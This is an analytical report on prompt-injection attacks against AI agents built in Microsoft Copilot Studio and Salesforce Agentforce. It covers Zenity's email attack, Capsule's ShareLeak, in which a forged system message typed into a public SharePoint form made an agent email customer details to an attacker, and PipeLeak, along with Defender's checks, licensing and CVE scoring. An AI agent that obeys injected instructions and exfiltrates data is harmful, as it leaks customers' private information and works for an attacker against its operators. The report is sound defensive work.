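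Data policies are more useful against experiments that nobody has reviewed, but they can fail. One did not trigger in ShareLeak, the later attack through a SharePoint form.

For a desk like Anna Berg's, the limit on the lookup and the fixed recipient seem the best choice. Together they would have stopped Zenity's fourth email whatever its wording, and they mostly inconvenience customers with unusual requests, whom staff can help. A sender list would shut out too many people, and full approval would use up much of the time the agent saves. Real-time protection is worth adding as a backup in case a maker forgets to restrict a tool or someone uploads a file by mistake. It is a poor substitute for the two settings because Defender can misjudge an action.

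In every Copilot Studio agent, without anyone having to set it, a change to the agent's tools takes effect only when someone republishes the agent. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* gives the example of an attacker who tries to persuade a support agent to add an action that forwards logs to an outside address, which this restriction prevents. It wouldn't have affected Zenity's attack, because Zenity's emails used only tools the agent already had.

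### The state of the controls in late 2026

It is unclear whether real-time protection ever left preview. A Microsoft notice that itelio reposted gave 10 December 2025 as the date for general availability, but also said that the release had been updated. In February 2026, Microsoft's set-up instructions still labelled the feature a preview, with the standard warning that preview features aren't meant for production use. In May, judeper's guide to governing agents, *Control 1.8*, reported that the documentation still pointed to a preview and advised companies to verify the status before relying on the feature. Microsoft's release plan gave June 2026 as the new date, but an overview that Microsoft published that month labels Defender's protection for AI agents as a preview.

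For at least the first eight months or so, a company with a live support agent had to either run it without the extra check or use a check that Microsoft didn't recommend for live agents.

The price also changed. Miller (2025), in *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents*, an analysis for the research firm Directions on Microsoft, reported that the feature was free during the preview. However, every user who benefited needed a Defender for Cloud Apps licence, which many companies already had through Microsoft 365 E5. It is unclear how to count those users when the agent corresponds with strangers.

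On 1 July 2026, Microsoft moved Defender's protection for Copilot Studio agents into Agent 365, its service for managing a company's AI agents. Miller (2026) writes in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* that this increased costs and that customers now need an Agent 365 license to get comparable features. They can buy it separately or as part of the Microsoft 365 E7 package, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Agent 365*.

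Microsoft's notice about the move is ambiguous. It lists real-time protection for Copilot Studio agents among the features that companies without an Agent 365 licence would lose on 1 July. But Microsoft also tells companies that use this protection through Defender for Cloud Apps that nothing changes and they don't need to act. Both statements could be true if the second applies only to companies with the new licence, but Microsoft doesn't state that explicitly. A company that set up the check in 2025 should test whether it still blocks anything, because its agents will answer customers exactly as before even if the check is gone.

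Agent 365 has its own real-time rules, which are separate from the Copilot Studio check. Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, explained them in August 2026. The default rule only records suspicious actions, and administrators have to create custom rules to block any. The rules cover tools that the agent reaches through Microsoft's Work IQ servers, which connect agents to Microsoft 365 data, or through a company's own MCP servers registered with Agent 365. They do not seem to cover a support agent's queries to Salesforce through an ordinary connector. Existing blocking rules in Agent 365 stopped blocking on 1 July, so companies had to define them again.

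The email query depends on the same licences. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)* required either Agent 365 or both Defender for Cloud Apps and Copilot Studio licences. Two administrators also had to switch on the agent inventory before there was anything to search. In July, Microsoft began moving that inventory to a new table. It promised to update its own queries, but security teams that had saved adapted copies would have to update them by hand.

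The maker's own settings, such as a fixed recipient or a restricted lookup, are simpler. The maker sets them when building the agent, so they require no Defender licence and have no one-second limit.

Companies that want real-time checks without Defender can connect a service from another vendor, such as Zenity, which found the flaw. Zenity's customer instructions describe an "In-line Webhook" switch that puts its product in Defender's place. On the product's promotional page, Zenity illustrates the danger with its own Black Hat demonstration.

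Zenity therefore gains when companies believe that Microsoft's built-in filters are not enough. Readers don't have to trust Zenity to accept its central finding, because Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and paid Zenity for reporting it. Zenity's promise that its own product can judge an agent's "intent" calls for more caution. Zenity gives no detection rate on the page where it makes this promise, just as Microsoft gives none for its invoice scenario.

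## November 2025 onwards: customer data leaves through a SharePoint form

On 24 November 2025, less than three months after Microsoft began previewing its checks on agents' actions, the start-up Capsule Security found another way to get customer data out of a Copilot Studio agent. Capsule's researchers typed instructions into a SharePoint form. The agent that processed the form then emailed customer details to an address the researchers had chosen. Capsule called the attack ShareLeak.

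After carrying out its own attack, Zenity Labs had warned that attackers could inject instructions through any untrusted source connected to an agent. A form that strangers fill in is one such source.

### From a comment box to an Outlook message

Suppose Anna Berg asks about her parcel through a company's contact form instead of by email. She types her question into a comment field, SharePoint stores it, and the new entry starts the agent. The agent in Microsoft's helpdesk exercise starts in nearly the same way, from a new ticket in a SharePoint list, but the company's own staff write those tickets. The form in Capsule's test was open to the public, according to Columbus's article for the technology site VentureBeat, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026).

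Capsule's text in the comment field imitated a system message. Software that uses a language model usually puts the developer's instructions in a system message and users' text in separately labeled messages, and models are trained to give the system message more authority. Columbus reports that Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's system instructions without cleaning it first. The model then followed the attacker's text as if the agent's maker had written it.

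Zenity had also passed its text off as part of the agent's instructions, but it used ordinary sentences and an apology. A forged label is easier to defend against than an apology, because a program can search for the label's characters and remove them before the text reaches the model. However, a model may accept a rough imitation of the label that the program fails to recognise.

The agent in the test could read connected SharePoint lists and send email through Outlook. It could extract data including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Neither article reports how many records came out or how many attempts failed, so ShareLeak, like Zenity's test, is a poor guide to how reliably such an attack works.

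The attacker needed no account because the agent already had access to the lists. Columbus interviewed Carter Rees, an executive at the company Reputation, who calls the agent a "confused deputy". This is an old computer security term for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

### A CVE with a score of 7.5

Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule found it. On 22 January it entered the public catalogue as CVE-2026-21520, with a score of 7.5 out of 10. Capsule published the details on 15 April.

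The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from a short list of properties. According to *Copilot Studio* (2026), a page on the flaw by the security company STAR Labs, an attacker could exploit it over a network, with low complexity and without an account or any action by a user. The possible loss of confidentiality was high, but the page lists no effect on the integrity of the data or the availability of the service.

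Each of these answers corresponds to a number in the CVSS formula. The four about how the attack works give

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The loss of confidentiality gives

6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60.

The two add up to about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. A flaw that also let the attacker change records freely would score 9.1. Zenity's email attack shares all these properties with ShareLeak, so it would presumably have scored 7.5 as well.

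The score doesn't reflect how many companies had a vulnerable agent. The "low complexity" rating also fits poorly, because CVSS uses it for attacks that should succeed repeatedly, and a language model may follow an instruction on one run but not on the next.

Microsoft disclosed very little about the fix. The official description, which Tenable reproduces on its page about the CVE, is one sentence saying that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network. It doesn't mention SharePoint, forms, email or prompt injection.

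stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the weakness as command injection, in which software builds a command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could change its meaning. Microsoft may therefore have changed how the platform cleans form entries or separates them from instructions. But the category describes only the flaw, so Microsoft could also have just adjusted a filter.

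For 83 days, customers could learn from the CVE entry that Copilot Studio had exposed data, but not that attackers could use a form to get it. Companies with public forms had no particular reason to check them until Capsule published its findings.

### Did the patch fail?

The headline of Columbus's article suggests that data still leaked after Microsoft's patch. Claw Times, a news site, understood the findings that way and reported that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". Claw Times also called the patch four months old, although Microsoft had released it three months earlier.

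The claim rests on one observation from Capsule's testing, in which Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but the agent still sent the data. Columbus reports this as part of Capsule's demonstration of the flaw. CSO Online includes it among Capsule's findings, then reports that Microsoft patched the issue after Capsule disclosed it. Claw Times credits the observation to VentureBeat. None of the three articles describes a test after 15 January.

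So the flag almost certainly came before the patch. During Capsule's test, Microsoft's software flagged the request, but the agent still sent the data. Microsoft patched the flaw after hearing about it. Claw Times seems to have mistaken Capsule's original test for a test of the patched software.

Capsule's commercial interest makes this order more likely. The company launched publicly on the day it published ShareLeak, with $7 million in funding and a product for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). A failed Microsoft patch would have been excellent publicity for the company, but neither Columbus nor CSO Online quotes Capsule as claiming one. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), a short summary from the same month, treats the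 flaw as fixed.

The evidence doesn't prove that the ShareLeak patch works. The main evidence is an entry published by STAR Labs that lists an official fix. The coverage of ShareLeak mentions no retest, whereas Zenity retested its emails the day after the April 2025 fix.

The flag matters more than the confusion about dates. In May 2025 Microsoft promised that Copilot Studio's built-in protection would detect and block malicious inputs. In Capsule's test, the software detected the request but didn't block it. It may have been set only to record a warning, or it may have flagged the request only after the email was sent. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a risk profile by another security vendor, counts this as detection without enforcement and marks down the platform's defences for it.

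### Why the data policy did not stop the email

Many companies use data loss prevention (DLP) policies to keep information from leaving. Columbus writes that the DLP policy never triggered in Capsule's test because the email went through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised.

This fits how data policies work in Copilot Studio. An administrator sorts connectors into groups, and an agent can't combine connectors from different groups. A policy can therefore keep customer data out of a personal file-sharing service, for example. But a company would normally leave SharePoint and Outlook in the same group, because both belong to Microsoft 365 and many ordinary workflows use them together. The policy then lets an agent use both, regardless of who receives the email.

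Other DLP tools scan outgoing messages for sensitive content. They can recognise card numbers fairly well because these follow a fixed pattern, but names and phone numbers appear in the signature of almost every business email. Columbus doesn't say which kind of policy Capsule tested, though his explanation fits the first kind better.

Restricting who the agent could email would have been more useful. Columbus advises companies to let such agents email only addresses within the organisation, which suits an agent that just passes form entries to staff.

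A customer-service agent is harder to secure when it answers a public form than when it answers email. A company's mail system can try to verify the sender's address on an email, but a form accepts whatever address the visitor types. An attacker can enter his own address and receive the reply, so the company also has to limit the agent's customer lookup to records that match the address on the form.

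Capsule sells a different remedy, a product that connects to the same point in Copilot Studio as Microsoft's real-time protection and uses small language models to judge each action before it runs. A check there could have stopped the email, but the coverage doesn't report whether Capsule tested the attack with such a check switched on. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told Columbus that judging an agent's intent will work only some of the time. CrowdStrike sells a rival approach, but his point applies to any check that relies on a model's judgement.

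Rees makes the opposite complaint, that deterministic rules are fundamentally insufficient for defending agents. He is right that nobody can write a rule for everything a flexible agent might do. But ShareLeak depended on the agent emailing an address the company had never approved, and a single rule could have prevented that.

### ShareLeak compared with Zenity's email attack

The two attacks differ most in how the attacker's text arrived and in how Microsoft recorded the flaw.

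| | Email attack, early 2025 | ShareLeak, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Email to an inbox open to anyone | Comment field in a public SharePoint form |
| Data | Staff file and Salesforce accounts | Customer details in SharePoint lists |
| Sending tool | "Send an email (V2)" | An Outlook action |
| Time to fix | 62 days from Zenity's report | 52 days from Capsule's discovery |
| Microsoft's severity rating | Critical | Critical |
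| Public record | No CVE found | CVE-2026-21520, score 7.5 |
| Customer action needed for the fix | None | None |

The two attacks may well have used the same tool to send the data, since "Send an email (V2)" is an action in Microsoft's Outlook connector. In both, the agent sent the data to an address the attacker supplied, using a tool its maker had deliberately given it.

A list of accepted senders doesn't apply to a SharePoint form, because the text doesn't come from a mailbox. The prompt injection filter that Microsoft added to Defender for Office 365 in July 2026 screens incoming mail, so it wouldn't normally check a comment typed into the form. A company that had secured its agent's inbox after reading about Zenity's attack could still have left the form unprotected.

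Capsule calls Microsoft's decision to assign a CVE "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. EchoLeak had received one earlier, but it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a finished assistant. Zenity's flaw got no CVE. Microsoft rated both that flaw and ShareLeak critical, so severity doesn't explain the difference. Both leaks also depended on how the maker had set up the agent, which makes setup a less convincing explanation. ShareLeak needed the maker to connect a public form, customer lists and an email tool. Microsoft may have changed its practice during 2025.

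Customers didn't have to install anything, because Microsoft made both fixes on its own servers. They still had to find out whether anyone had used the flaw against them. Columbus recommends checking for signs of an attack between 24 November, when Capsule found the flaw, and 15 January, when Microsoft patched it. That period starts too late, because the flaw existed before Capsule found it. A careful company would check back to the day it first connected a form to its agent.

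If Microsoft's software logged the suspicious request it flagged, the company might find a warning, which would make ShareLeak easier to trace than an attack the classifiers missed.

STAR Labs lists the flaw as not exploited. The leaks that Columbus and CSO Online describe took place in Capsule's own tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the flaw in its AI incident monitor under the title *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), which could give the impression that companies lost data.

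### What ShareLeak reveals about the April 2025 fix

Capsule found ShareLeak exactly seven months after Microsoft blocked Zenity's emails. Despite the April fix, instructions injected by a stranger could still take over a Copilot Studio agent and make it email private data to an outside address. One would expect this if the fix was mainly a filter, as Zenity inferred, and left the agents' access and email tools unchanged.

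ShareLeak is weaker evidence about the quality of that filter. Capsule used a form, and Microsoft may screen form entries differently from emails. Capsule also forged a system message, which Zenity did not do in its emails. The test therefore doesn't show that a reworded version of Zenity's emails would have got through in November 2025.

Zenity had predicted that attackers would get past the filter by finding wordings it didn't detect. But if the same kind of classifier flagged Capsule's request, it did detect the attack, and the failure came afterwards, when the agent was allowed to continue. Training the classifier on more examples wouldn't solve that problem. Microsoft would have to make sure that a warning stops the agent.

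### PipeLeak and the argument over human approval

Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and named it PipeLeak. The attacker puts instructions into a public form for sales enquiries, which Salesforce calls leads. When an employee later asks the agent to review the lead, the agent fetches other leads from the CRM and emails them to the attacker.

Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told Columbus that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM". As with Zenity's claim about an entire CRM, the coverage doesn't say how many records the test database contained.

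According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the email route "configuration-specific". The company pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz objected that "if the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent".

His objection has some merit for a support agent that answers a thousand emails a day. It is weaker for PipeLeak, where an employee has just asked the agent to review a lead and is presumably still at the screen. Confirming one outgoing email would take that employee a few seconds, and reading a customer record wouldn't need approval. The agent in ShareLeak started with nobody present, so the same safeguard would have been more of a burden there.

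Capsule's complaint about insecure defaults is stronger, because an optional approval step protects only the companies that turn it on, and a company that doesn't know about the attack has little reason to do so.

Claw Times, crediting VentureBeat, reports that a spokesperson later said Salesforce had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default when agents send email. The change may not cover custom actions, which Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* says can still send email without confirmation unless the company using the agent turns on the setting for each one.

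Microsoft acknowledged a flaw in its product more openly than Salesforce did, by assigning a CVE. Salesforce had not assigned one when Capsule published. But Salesforce's change addresses the step where the data leaves, so it can stop an attack however the attacker words it, provided the employee reads the message before confirming. Microsoft's short description of the ShareLeak fix does not indicate a comparable change to how Copilot Studio agents send email.

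In September 2025 the security company Noma Labs disclosed ForcedLeak, another injection through a form in Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses an agent could send data to. According to Capsule, PipeLeak got around this restriction by using email.

### Later flaws and the missing retest

Adversa AI's profile of Copilot Studio, current in August 2026, lists four CVEs for the platform, of which ShareLeak is the most recent. The other three date from 2024 and are conventional software flaws, such as one that let a signed-in attacker use Copilot Studio to send requests into Microsoft's internal systems. The list is a selection, so it doesn't rule out a later flaw. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026)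 describe two other leaks, which affected Microsoft's ready-made assistants rather than agents built in Copilot Studio.

Adversa's numerical scores deserve some caution, because it adds penalties for demonstrated attacks and so gives Copilot Studio 5 out of 4 in four categories. One of its recommendations also doesn't match the attack it addresses. It suggests requiring a sign-in for web chat to defend against the route used in ShareLeak, but those instructions arrived through a SharePoint form. Its suggestion that agents which read untrusted input should only be able to email internal recipients is much better.

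Adversa still relies on Zenity's test from early 2025 as evidence that an email can make an agent leak CRM data, and cites no repeat of that test on the models Copilot Studio now offers. Microsoft has since changed the platform's filters and added a second engine for running agents, so the old result can't establish how a current agent would respond. Even without a filter, a newer model might ignore the instructions in Zenity's emails but still follow instructions worded differently.

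Resending the original four emails would therefore reveal little. A tester would need to try many different wordings, through both an inbox and a form, and count how often the agent sent out customer data. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the tester could be about 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind was below 1%. That result would be much less reassuring against an attacker who keeps trying than against one who tries once.
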